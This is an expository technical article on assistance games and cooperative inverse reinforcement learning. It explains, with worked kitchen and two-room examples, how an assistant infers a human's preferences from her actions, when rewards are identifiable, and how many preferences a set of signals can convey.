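# When human actions can reveal preferences to an assistant

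## An assistant that must learn preferences from actions

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one party helping another when only the party being helped knows what would count as help. It has two players, a human and an assistant, which is typically a robot or a piece of software. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences. The assistant starts without knowing these preferences and has to learn about them from what the human does. Researchers in artificial intelligence use such games to study machines that serve a person's goals without anyone first writing those goals down as a formula. "Preferences" covers anything that determines the shared goal. In a programming task, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero*, it could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass.

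The human and the assistant want the same thing, but the assistant has to learn what that is from the human's actions. Each action both affects the world and gives the assistant evidence about her preferences, and an action that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other. How much the assistant can learn depends on how many actions are available to her, how she chooses among them, and how the assistant interprets her choices.

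### One round

The smallest version of the game lasts a single round. In the notation of Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, it runs like this:

1. Nature (the game theorist's name for chance) draws a preference parameter θ from a set Θ of N candidates.
2. The human sees θ and takes an action a_H, one of M_H open to her.
3. The assistant sees a_H but not θ, and responds with an action a_A, one of M_A open to it.
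4. Both receive the reward r(a_H, a_A; θ).

A human policy π_H is a rule that assigns an action to every preference. An assistant policy π_A assigns a response to every human action. If nature draws θ with probability P(θ), the pair of policies is worth, on average,

Σ_θ P(θ) · r(π_H(θ), π_A(π_H(θ)); θ).

The human's action occurs twice in this expression, once as a thing done and once as the assistant's only input.

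Suppose a woman comes home wanting tea with milk with probability 1/2, tea with lemon with probability 1/4, or soup with probability 1/4. She can switch on the kettle or put a saucepan on the stove, and her household robot can then fetch a mug or a bowl. The pair earn half a point if she picks the right appliance and half a point if the robot picks the right vessel. She switches on the kettle if she wants either tea and puts a saucepan on the stove if she wants soup.

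The robot hears the kettle and updates its belief b, a probability for each θ, by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · π_H(a_H | θ) / Σ_θ′ b(θ′) · π_H(a_H | θ′),

where π_H(a_H | θ) is the probability that she would take this action if her preferences were θ. Soup drops to zero, tea with milk rises to 2/3 and tea with lemon to 1/3. Milk was twice as likely as lemon before the kettle and is twice as likely after it. Ten more evenings of the same wish and the same kettle would leave that ratio where it stands. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, make the same point about any two goals under which the observed action is equally likely: the assistant learns nothing that separates them.

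People also slip, and most models of observed behaviour allow for it. The usual choice is a *Boltzmann-rational* human, who takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

π_H(a_H | θ) = exp(β · Q(a_H; θ)) / Σ_a exp(β · Q(a; θ)).

Here Q(a; θ) is the value of action a under θ, and β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best action, or is split evenly among the best ones if several tie. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) uses the formula as a first guess about a new user, then corrects it by observing that user's actions. In the kitchen, with β = 4 and only her own half point counted in Q, a woman who wants soup goes to the stove about 88% of the time and switches on the kettle by mistake 12% of the time. A robot that hears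 the kettle now assigns 64% to milk, 32% to lemon and 4% to soup. Allowing for mistakes makes soup possible again but doesn't help the robot tell whether she wants milk or lemon.

### Many rounds

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the version that goes on for many rounds, and researchers call it a CIRL game after the title. They speak of a robot where this account has an assistant. With the letters adjusted accordingly, the game is a tuple

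M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_A}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of world states, and A_H and A_A are the two players' sets of actions. T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the players take actions a_H and a_A. Θ is the set of possible preferences, as before, and the reward r(s, a_H, a_A; θ) may now also depend on the state. P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and preferences. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

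Nature first draws s₀ and θ from P₀. The human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. In every round, both players observe the state, act, receive the same reward and see what the other did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the players act simultaneously; if the human instead acts first and the game ends after one round, it is the same as the kitchen game. Policies may depend on the full history of states and actions, and the players want the pair of policies with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

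Both players know the prior P₀, which gives the assistant its initial belief. The human has also seen everything the assistant has seen, so she can track its belief if she knows which policy it attributes to her. After each of her actions, the assistant updates its belief by the same rule as in the kitchen, with π_H(a_H | s, b; θ) as the likelihood. The transition probabilities T do not depend on θ, so the assistant learns about her preferences only from her choices, not from how the world responds to the players.

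Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and this belief, b, so the assistant does not need to remember anything beyond b. They proved this by turning the two-player game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the planner cannot see part of the state. Here the planner is an imaginary coordinator of both players, and the hidden part is θ. "Optimal" means the best the two players could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ. The researchers concede that nobody can program a real user that way.

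### What "revealed" can mean

The robot heard the kettle and fetched a mug, which was the right thing to do whichever tea the woman wanted. Whether her action revealed her preferences depends on how strictly we define "reveal."

The strictest reading requires the assistant to know θ exactly, which means assigning probability 1 to its true value. The kettle example does not meet this requirement.

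A less strict reading allows several candidates to remain if they differ only in ways that never change behaviour in any situation. For example, a second θ might make every outcome worth exactly twice as much. A woman who always picks the best action would act the same under both, and the right help would also be the same. (A Boltzmann-rational woman with a fixed β does reveal the scale, because she errs less often when more is at stake.) Theorems on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of a reward function from behaviour, establish which differences an observer can never detect. An observer can distinguish a preference for milk from a preference for lemon, because they lead to different actions once somebody opens the refrigerator.

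On the least demanding reading, the assistant has an action a_A that is best under every θ that still has positive probability, so the assistant knows what to do even though it does not know why she wants it. The kettle example meets this condition because a mug is right for both teas.

For this game, this last kind of knowledge is enough, because the reward r(a_H, a_A; θ) depends on what the assistant does and not on what it believes. A robot that someone had told "milk" would have fetched the same mug and earned the same half point. An assistant can always do something weaker, which is to pick the action with the best average value over its belief, but that action may be wrong for the actual user. Fern and colleagues build a practical method on such an average, weighting the value of each action under each goal by the probability of the goal. They note that when the belief is badly split,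 the method often prefers to do nothing, which at least does not set the user back.

An assistant can be helpful while knowing little about a person's exact goal. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft in which the assistant helps a player build one of more than 10^400 possible houses. The assistant needs very little knowledge of which house it is to help dig the foundation, but a good deal to help with the final decorations.

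The same holds in the kitchen if the robot's job is instead to either pour milk or slice a lemon, with half a point for the right choice. After the kettle, it should pour milk, which will be right with probability 2/3. The expected total is then 5/6 of a point, compared with a full point if the robot knew θ. The woman's action and the robot's belief are the same as before, but the new task changes which distinctions matter.

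How much an assistant should worry about ambiguity in θ depends on how long θ stays the same. In a CIRL game θ is fixed, so an ambiguity that is harmless now may matter in a later round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change from one round to the next, so more precise knowledge of θ in one round may be useless in the next. An assistant that will have to work in kitchens nobody has described to it is in the worst position, because it cannot tell in advance which distinctions it will need. It would be safe only if it knew every distinction in θ that could ever matter.

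### A human who is watched and a human who is read

So far the woman has acted as she would if she were alone. IRL usually assumes that people behave this way, doing what is optimal, or nearly so, for the task itself. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell described this as the assumption that the person does not know the robot is watching. Someone who does know has reason to act differently. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making coffee quickly is an inefficient way to teach coffee-making, and a person who wanted the robot to learn would also show it where the spare supplies are.

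In the one-round game, a human who is merely watched picks the action that is worth most on its own. If she knows that the assistant is inferring her preferences from her actions, she instead picks the a_H that maximizes r(a_H, π_A(a_H); θ), which includes the value of the help her action will bring. This shared payoff already rewards teaching, so the game needs no separate bonus for it. The literature calls a human who chooses her actions partly to inform *pedagogic*, and an assistant that interprets her actions as chosen in this way *pragmatic*.

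Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example small enough to check by hand. A human and a robot are building a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human will add one more, followed by the robot. Goal A requires both new blocks at the side, while goal B requires one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human wants A and puts her block at the side.

A robot that assumes a merely watched human computes as follows. With goal A she would certainly have done this; with goal B she would have done it half the time, since either order is equally good. If the robot began with a belief of 1/4 in A, it ends with

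(1/4 · 1) / (1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · 1/2) = 0.4.

B is still the more likely goal, so the robot puts its block on top and finishes the wrong shape. If she had started on top instead, the robot would have put its block at the side and still finished the wrong shape. If the robot's starting belief in A is below 1/3, no move gets her the shape she wants.

A pedagogic human with goal B would break the tie by always starting on top, which loses her nothing. A block at the side can then only mean A, and a robot that knows this goes from 1/4 to certainty. The human puts the same block in the same place in both cases. The cases differ in what she would have done with the other goal, and in whether the robot knows it. Bayes' rule needs the likelihood of the action under every θ, so what the robot can infer from a single action depends on her entire policy, including the parts she never uses.

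In this game the human loses nothing by sending the clearer signal, but in other games she has to give up some immediate reward to send it. A signal also works only if the two players agree on the signalling code, which consists of her policy and the assistant policy that interprets it. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a game in which the human is still learning which option is best. Purely communicative strategies could reach optimal performance, but they could also do arbitrarily badly when the assistant decoded her actions by a different rule from the one she used to encode them.

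### From hidden goals to a cooperative game

The formal study of assistance began with models in which the assistant watches the human act. In 2007 Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published a short version of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, which treats the assistant's task as a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's goal. The goal might be the dish a cook has in mind or the folder a computer user is looking for. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) named a class of such problems hidden-goal Markov decision processes, and the longer 2014 article develops them in full. The user and assistant take turns, and the assistant may pass.

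The tuple that defines a hidden-goal problem includes the user's policy, which the CIRL tuple does not. This policy is a fixed table of how likely she is to take each action in each state for each goal. It need not be a good policy, but Fern and colleagues expected it to be informative because people pursuing a goal often reveal it in their first few actions, even while the assistant does nothing. The user is treated as part of the environment, and because her policy is fixed, she cannot respond to the assistant's beliefs by choosing clearer actions.

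IRL, the other ancestor, had the opposite gap. It recovered a reward function from behaviour but left open whose reward the machine should pursue. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a robot that watches someone's morning routine and naively adopts the reward it has inferred will wash its own face and try to drink the coffee. It should instead make coffee for the person while they wash their face.

CIRL addresses this by having the assistant share the human's payoff from the start, as the hidden-goal models had done, but it solves for the human's policy instead of treating it as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the hidden goal as a special case of θ and say the key difference between the two models is how they treat the human. Hadfield-Menell has since used "assistance game" for a wider family, with CIRL as its simplest member, but most later papers treat the two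 names as synonyms.

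## What an observer can learn from a human who acts optimally

A robot that watches a person for long enough can learn her policy by counting. If every situation keeps recurring, the fraction of times she takes action a in situation s converges to π(a | s). In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assumed that the observer already knew the policy perfectly and asked what it could infer about the reward behind it. Most identifiability theorems make the same assumption, so the limits they establish hold however long the robot watches.

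In these theorems, the human ignores the observer and acts optimally for her own reward r(s, a), which takes the place of θ. The observer knows how her actions change the world. Her preferences are identifiable if no two different candidate rewards would produce the same distribution of observations.

### One choice from a menu

Suppose the woman from the kitchen can have soup, tea with milk or tea with lemon, and she always takes what she likes best. If she takes the tea with milk, the observer learns that she likes it at least as much as either alternative. The observer can't tell whether the tea with lemon is a close second or a distant third, because she will take the tea with milk again tomorrow either way.

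A woman who sometimes takes something else gives away more. If she is Boltzmann-rational with temperature λ, the inverse of the earlier β, the odds between any two options satisfy

log[π(a) / π(a′)] = [r(a) − r(a′)] / λ.

If she takes milk 60% of the time, lemon 20% and soup 20%, the odds of milk against lemon are 3 to 1. At temperature 1, milk is therefore worth ln 3, or about 1.10, more than lemon, and lemon and soup are worth the same. The observer now learns how much she prefers one option to another, as well as which she likes best, but precise estimates take many choices. With a hundred choices between milk and lemon at these odds, the observer can estimate the 1.10 difference with a standard error of about 0.23, and halving that error takes four times as many choices.

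The absolute level stays hidden, because adding 5 to all three values leaves every ratio as it was. The observer also has to know λ from somewhere, since at temperature 2 the same odds would mean a gap of 2.20. (A later section deals with observers who don't know how reliably a person chooses.)

A person whose choices follow Boltzmann probabilities can still be choosing optimally. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain how economists have long justified this view. In their models, each option's value to the chooser includes a small, passing taste that the observer cannot see. She always picks the best option, tastes included. If the tastes follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, her choices have exactly the Boltzmann probabilities.

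### The rewards that fit one policy

Over many rounds, an action matters both for what it pays now and for where it leads. An observer sees only the combined effect. In 2000 Ng and Russell, who introduced IRL to machine learning, worked out which rewards are compatible with a given policy when the human optimizes exactly. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for rewards R(s) that depend only on the state. Write P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, P_π for the same matrix under the policy, and I for the identity matrix. The policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

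(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every component. The vector (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists what each state is worth to someone who follows π from there on. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a compares where π leads next with where a would lead. The inequality thus requires that a single departure from the policy never pays.

Suppose the woman spends her days in a kitchen or a study, and each hour she either stays where she is or changes rooms. She always goes to the kitchen and stays there, so the inequalities reduce to R(kitchen) ≥ R(study). Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the study fit, and so do 100 and 99, or 5 and −5. Half of all pairs of numbers fit, so knowing her whole policy rules out only the other half. In any finite problem, some policy must be optimal for infinitely many reward functions, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and a continuum of reward functions.

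Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit. A person who gets nothing from either room might do anything, including heading for the kitchen, so the zero reward is compatible with every policy in every environment. Amin and Singh conclude that an algorithm guaranteed to recognize true indifference would have to misjudge somebody who does care, because an indifferent person might act exactly like her. They therefore don't require an algorithm to recognize indifference.

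Two reward functions can represent the same preferences even if they differ in scale or by a constant added to every state, as (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) do. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability and consider it superficial. They use *experimental* unidentifiability for two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. In one of their mazes, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y along the way is rewarding too, and the agent picks shortest paths that pass through it. An observer can't tell which explanation is right from the agent's behaviour in that maze.

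There is a further family of changes that an observer cannot detect, and it is less obvious. Ng and two co-authors described it in 1999 under the name *potential-based shaping*. Pick any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add to the reward for each step from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If γ = 1/2 and the potential is 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the study, walking into the kitchen adds 5 to her reward and walking out subtracts 10. If she walks in and leaves an hour later, discounting reduces the loss of 10 to 5, which cancels the bonus. If she walks in and stays for good, she loses 5 each further hour, and these losses, discounted, also add up to 5. In general, the terms cancel in succession until only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting state. Every plan from a given start gains or loses the same amount, so her choice among plans does not change.

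### What noise reveals and what stays free

In the menu example, the observer could use the human's occasional lapses to infer how much the human preferred one option to another. Lapses in sequential behaviour also remove much of the ambiguity about preferences, and Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what ambiguity remains.

Their human is *entropy-regularized*: besides her reward she receives a bonus for keeping her choices varied, which makes her behave like a Boltzmann chooser who looks ahead. At temperature 1, let V(s) be the value of being in state s and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a there. Then

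Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],  V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a),  π(a | s) = exp[Q(s, a) − V(s)].

Take the logarithm of the expression for π, substitute the one for Q and solve for the reward:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows π, γ and the transition probabilities behind the expectation, but not V, and the policy does not constrain V. For any choice of V, we can define r by the formula. Then Q(s, a) equals log π(a | s) + V(s). Since the probabilities π(a | s) sum to 1, log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) equals V(s), so V is the value function of this reward and π is optimal for it. The term V(s) − γE[V(s′)] is again potential-based shaping, averaged over the next state, with Φ = −V.

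Counting dimensions gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

For the two rooms this means four rewards, two observed numbers and two free ones. Let the woman be less single-minded than before: in the kitchen she stays 3/4 of the time, and in the study she stays or leaves with equal probability. With γ = 1/2, three arbitrary choices of V give these rewards:

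| V(kitchen), V(study) | Stay in kitchen | Leave kitchen | Stay in study | Leave study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 2, 0 | 0.71 | 0.61 | −0.69 | −1.69 |
| 0, 2 | −0.29 | −2.39 | 0.31 | 1.31 |

The rewards in the middle row describe a kitchen-lover, who enjoys the kitchen whatever she does in it and suffers in the study. The rewards in the bottom row describe a study-lover, for whom the reverse is true. Both women choose to stay 75% of the time when they are in the kitchen and 50% of the time when they are in the study. One of the two free dimensions is harmless, because raising both values of V equally only adds a constant to all four rewards. The kitchen-lover and the study-lover differ along the other dimension.

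*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a fully known policy leaves so much about the reward open because her choice in a state depends only on differences between the values of the actions available there. Raising the values of all the actions in one state equally doesn't change her behaviour. The same was true of the menu, but it had only one state, so only one constant was missing. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states and actions to very general spaces. There, too, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity, except that the observer also learns nothing about rewards in situations she reaches with probability zero, such as being in a cellar she never visits.

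More watching cannot help an assistant tell apart two rewards that lead to the same optimal policy and the same distribution of trajectories. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) argues this by comparing two worlds, one for each reward. The data have the same distribution in both worlds, so any method of analysis returns the same answers with the same probabilities. An assistant may start with a prior that favours the kitchen-lover, but watching will not change the odds. If the two women need different help, any rule the assistant follows is as likely to give the kitchen-lover's help to the other woman as to the kitchen-lover herself.

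### When the ambiguity matters

Whether the two women need different help depends on what the assistant will use the inferred reward for. Any row of the table is enough to predict what either woman will do next in the same two rooms, or to copy her. Any row is also enough to compare two plans that begin in the same room and use the same moves. For example, in all three rows, staying in the kitchen for good is worth 1.50 more than walking to the study and staying there.

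Suppose that builders will close one of the rooms before she gets up, and the robot must choose the room where she will spend her days. She won't be walking between them, so the robot must compare two starting points. If she is the kitchen-lover, staying in the kitchen permanently is worth 1.42 and staying in the study is worth −1.39. If she is the study-lover, the values are −0.58 and 0.61. Shaping shifts the value of every plan from a given start by the same amount, but that amount differs between starts, and the robot can't infer the difference from her past behaviour.

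Changes to the transition probabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose the door between the rooms jams, so that an attempt to leave succeeds with probability 1/2. If each woman re-optimizes for the reward in her row, the kitchen-lover will stay in the study 59% of the time and the study-lover 41%, although they were indistinguishable when the door worked. Rawat and Rust state that, in general, rewards that fit the same behaviour under one set of transition probabilities can predict different behaviour under another.

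This is consistent with the 1999 result that shaping preserves optimal policies in *every* environment, because that result concerns a bonus, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), that depends on the state she actually reaches. When the door jams, the bonus changes with the next state and still cancels. A learned reward r(s, a) contains the bonus averaged over next states using the old probabilities, and that average is now wrong.

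This is a problem for an assistant, because helping someone often means changing what her actions lead to. A robot alters the transition law when it repairs the door, or when it fetches a mug while she is still at the kettle.

Still, some predictions about a changed world are the same for every reward consistent with the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite several theorems about such cases. One, by Rolland and colleagues (2022), applies to an observer who has seen behaviour in several environments. If the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, what the observer learns will transfer to new environments even if it does not fully determine the reward. Economists care about this because they often want to predict how people will respond to a policy that nobody has tried. For example, Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records contain little about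 how people behave under a low tax, so Gillingham and colleagues (2022) had to estimate buyers' preferences to simulate one.

### Assumptions that pick out one reward

The simplest way to fill in the n missing numbers is to assume them. Economists usually assume that in each state the reward of one action, the *anchor*, is known in advance, which supplies all n. If staying put has a reward of zero in both rooms, the formula for r gives V(kitchen) = 0.58 and V(study) = 1.39, so the reward is −1.50 for leaving the kitchen and 0.41 for leaving the study.

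These figures are correct only if the rewards assumed to be zero really are zero. If the woman likes sitting in her kitchen, the model still reproduces her behaviour perfectly, but its rewards are wrong, and no test on the same data will reveal the mistake. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, shown in the first row of the table, where the reward of each action is the logarithm of its probability. This reward fits any behaviour because it just restates how often she takes each action as a preference.

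An anchor is plausible in some settings. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialized fiction chapter by chapter. A reader can always quit, and then she neither pays nor reads, so it is reasonable to value quitting at zero.

Another assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. Observed behaviour can contradict this assumption. In the two-room example, staying in the kitchen and leaving it would have to give the same reward, which by the formula requires V(kitchen) − V(study) = 2.20. The woman's behaviour in the study requires the same difference to be 0, so no reward based on the room alone can explain her behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that a state-only reward exists only if a certain system of linear equations has a solution. The reward is then unique up to a constant if the person's actions have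 sufficiently varied effects on the next state.

The human's own actions have to cause those effects. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. One state is worth 10 more than the rest, but the agent cannot make reaching it more likely. The agent therefore acts at random, exactly as it would if all states were equally good.

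### A second environment, or a deadline

The kitchen-lover and the study-lover began to act differently from each other as soon as the door jammed, so an observer can use a change of environment as evidence of what a human prefers. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are often enough to recover the reward up to a constant, provided that the human has the same reward and is entropy-regularized in both.

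The new environment may differ only in the discount factor. Suppose on some days the woman knows a taxi will take her away at the end of the hour. She then has no reason to look ahead, so γ is effectively 0. On those days, the kitchen-lover stays in the study 73% of the time and the study-lover 27%.

The observer can also compute the answer directly. The log-odds of staying in the kitchen on a taxi day equal r(stay) − r(leave), which is 0.10 for the kitchen-lover. On an ordinary day they equal the same difference plus γ[V(kitchen) − V(study)], for a total of ln 3, or 1.10. The future term is therefore 1.00, and with γ = 1/2 the kitchen must be worth 2 more than the study. This determines the harmful dimension and leaves only the constant unknown, which does not affect her actions.

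In general, each environment leaves its own set of undetectable changes to the reward, and a change escapes both only if it belongs to both sets. Mark the second environment with a tilde. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the equations

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]  for every s and a

have no solutions except those in which w and w̃ are constant. There are nk equations in 2n unknowns. Constants always solve them, so the rank of the system can be at most 2n − 1, and it must reach this maximum. For the two rooms the required rank is 3. Either the taxi or the jamming door achieves it.

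Some pairs of environments fail the test. For example, working days and rest days might alternate no matter what she does. Adding c to the reward of every working day and subtracting c/γ from every rest day then does not change her choices, and the same holds in any other environment with the same alternation and the same γ. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the failure in terms of shaping: identification is impossible if one non-trivial potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same altered reward.

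Passing the rank test may not be enough in practice either. Cao and colleagues caution that when the equations are close to losing rank, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. I expect discount factors as close as 0.50 and 0.51 would be of little use to a real robot.

A known deadline can replace the second environment. In her final hour, the woman cares only about that hour (and any terminal payoff, which the observer must know). In the hour before that, she also considers the next one. Her policy changes as the deadline approaches, so the observer can compare the hours as it compared taxi days with ordinary ones. Cao and colleagues show that this works when the reward itself does not change over time, when there is some time at which she could be in any of the states, and when her possible action sequences divide her time among the states in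 n linearly independent ways. For the two rooms, two hours starting in the kitchen would be enough.

Kim and colleagues studied the deadline case for worlds without chance. An entropy-regularized human in such a world picks whole paths with probability proportional to the exponential of their total reward, so the observer can work out how much better one path is than another. They call this *weak* identifiability. The observer has to solve a system of linear equations to get from these totals to the reward of each action in each state. Each path contributes one equation, whose coefficients count how often the path uses each combination of state and action. If the paths are varied enough to determine every unknown, the reward is *strongly* identifiable.

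### An experimenter who chooses the environments

So far the observer has had no control over the human's environment. Amin and Singh let the observer choose it, and they assume the human always acts optimally, so there are no mistakes to learn from. If the observer can set any transition probabilities on d states, it can recover the reward to precision ε, up to scale and shift, in a number of experiments that grows only as log(d/ε).

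The observer first looks for the best state. It pairs the states and gives the human two actions in each state, one that keeps her there and one that takes her to the partner state. She prefers whichever state of the pair she settles in. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half of the candidates, so with 16 states it takes four experiments to find the best state and four more to find the worst.

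Next, in each remaining state, the human can stay for certain or accept a lottery that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter raises α if she accepts and lowers it if she declines. The α at which she becomes indifferent gives the state's position on a scale from worst to best. Seven rounds, again run for all states in parallel, bring the error below 0.01. Fifteen experiments in total therefore measure all 16 values, whereas a single environment might have left half of all reward functions consistent with her behavior.

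Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can rearrange a person's world like that. In a more realistic version, the experimenter has a fixed set of environments and at each step picks the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of possible rewards. They prove that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. They also measured how inaccurate the results can be with a single environment. On a grid of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth 0, they tried standard IRL in 100 random mazes with a range of settings. Even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

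Amin, Jiang and Singh followed this up in 2017, showing that exact optimizers reveal a state-only reward up to scale and shift if the observer sees them in several suitably chosen environments. Cao and colleagues contrast this with their own result for entropy-regularized humans, whom the observer typically needs to see in just two environments, which need not be hand-picked. These humans' suboptimal actions also reveal the reward's scale.

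A household robot could run mild experiments without moving any walls by changing its own behaviour, which is part of the woman's environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) examines what an observer can learn about the follower's reward in a game where one player leads and the other responds. Whether the reward can be recovered exactly from one fixed pair of policies again depends on whether a linear system is invertible. The paper therefore aims for a reward that produces approximately the same best responses as the true one, which is closer to what an assistant needs, though a fixed pair of policies may not be enough to find even that.

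### Decisions under uncertainty

Amin and Singh's procedure used lotteries to get exact numbers from a person who never errs. People also face such lotteries in ordinary life, whenever they must act before they know the facts. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies how much an observer can learn from them. Its framework, *inverse decision theory*, covers single yes-or-no decisions.

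The main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1. If the patient is having a heart attack with probability q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c with treatment and q(1 − c) without it, so the doctor should treat exactly when q ≥ c. An observer who knows q for each patient can therefore learn c by finding the probability at which the doctor starts treating. If a doctor treats at 12% and above but never below 10%, c is between those figures, which means the doctor considers a missed heart attack seven to nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

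The observer learns the threshold c faster when more patients fall near it. Estimating c to within ε takes on the order of 1/(p_c ε) decisions, where p_c is the density of cases around c. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and estimating c to within 0.01 takes on the order of a hundred decisions. If borderline cases are ten times rarer, it takes on the order of a thousand.

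When every test is conclusive, there are no borderline cases and p_c is zero. All doctors then treat the sick and send the healthy home, whatever their c, so the observer learns nothing about c, however many decisions it sees. Laidlaw and Russell remark that this is counterintuitive, since earlier researchers had expected uncertainty to make IRL harder.

Chance helps the observer when it varies the trade-offs a person faces, as it does for the doctor. Her two options lead to different lotteries, and patients with different symptoms present her with different pairs of lotteries. Kim and colleagues' counterexample gives little support to the older view, because chance concealed the agent's preferences there by making all actions lead to the same lottery, which left the agent nothing to choose between.

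This method requires the observer to know the probability q on which the doctor acts. If she overestimates the risk of a heart attack, she treats more patients, and an observer who doesn't know this will think she minds unnecessary treatment less than she does. A full description of her preferences would say how bad she considers each of the four combinations of decision and truth, but Laidlaw and Russell show that only the ratio c affects what she does. Her decisions don't reveal how much it distresses her that people have heart attacks at all, because that distress adds the same amount to both of her options, as V did in the two rooms. An assistant doesn't need to know this to help her decide whom to treat.

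## How many preferences a set of actions can signal

The woman in the two rooms and the emergency doctor acted without regard to the observer. A fully cooperative human can do better by agreeing on a signalling code with the assistant before she learns θ, then choosing her actions with that code in mind. How well this works depends on how many actions she can choose from and how many different responses the assistant may need to give.

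Suppose a panel beside the kitchen door has three buttons. Pressing a button only lights a lamp that the robot can see, so the woman loses nothing by signalling. She wants one of eight things, all equally likely: tea with milk, tea with lemon, coffee, cocoa, soup, porridge, salad or toast.

### One action for every preference

A separating policy uses a different action for every preference, so the number of preferences N can be at most the number of human actions M_H. If there are more preferences than actions, at least two preferences must share an action, and an assistant that sees this action cannot tell which of those preferences the human has.

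Suppose the robot has to name her wish and earns a point if it is right. Its policy attaches one answer to each button, so it has at most M_H different answers in all. It can only be right when her wish is among them. If all N preferences are equally likely, the probability of success is therefore at most

M_H / N.

With eight wishes and three buttons, the robot can pick the right wish with probability 3/8 (37.5%) at best, compared with 1/8 if it guesses without a signal. Randomizing doesn't help, because a pair of random policies is a lottery over pairs of deterministic ones, and no deterministic pair does better than 3/8.

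Any code that uses all three buttons reaches the bound. She might give two wishes a button each and put the other six on the third button, or she might split the wishes three, three and two. Either way, the robot names one wish per button and is right for three of the eight. If some wishes are more likely than others, the best code lets the robot name the M_H most likely ones. With N − 1 actions for N preferences, the robot then fails only on the least likely preference, so some code succeeds at least (N − 1)/N of the time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this fact in one of their proofs.

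### One action for every response

Now suppose the robot has to fetch the right vessel instead of naming the woman's wish. The four hot drinks go in a mug, the soup, porridge and salad in a bowl, and the toast on a plate. If the woman uses one button for each vessel, the robot will always fetch the right one, although it still could not name her wish correctly more than three times in eight.

When signals are free, the reward u(a_A; θ) does not depend on the human's action a_H. A set of assistant actions is a *cover* if it contains a best action for every preference, and the minimum cover is the smallest such set. The players can earn the maximum reward under every preference exactly when the minimum cover has at most M_H members.

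For one direction, suppose the cover has at most M_H members. The players can then reserve a different human action for each member. The human takes the action reserved for a member that is best for her θ, and the assistant responds with that member.

For the other direction, suppose a pair of policies earns the maximum under every θ. The assistant has one response to each human action, so its responses form a set B with at most M_H members. Whatever θ is, the response it gives is a best one, so B contains a best action for every θ. B is therefore a cover, and the minimum cover cannot be larger than B. (If the assistant randomizes, every policy it plays with positive probability must pass the same test, so the conclusion stands.)

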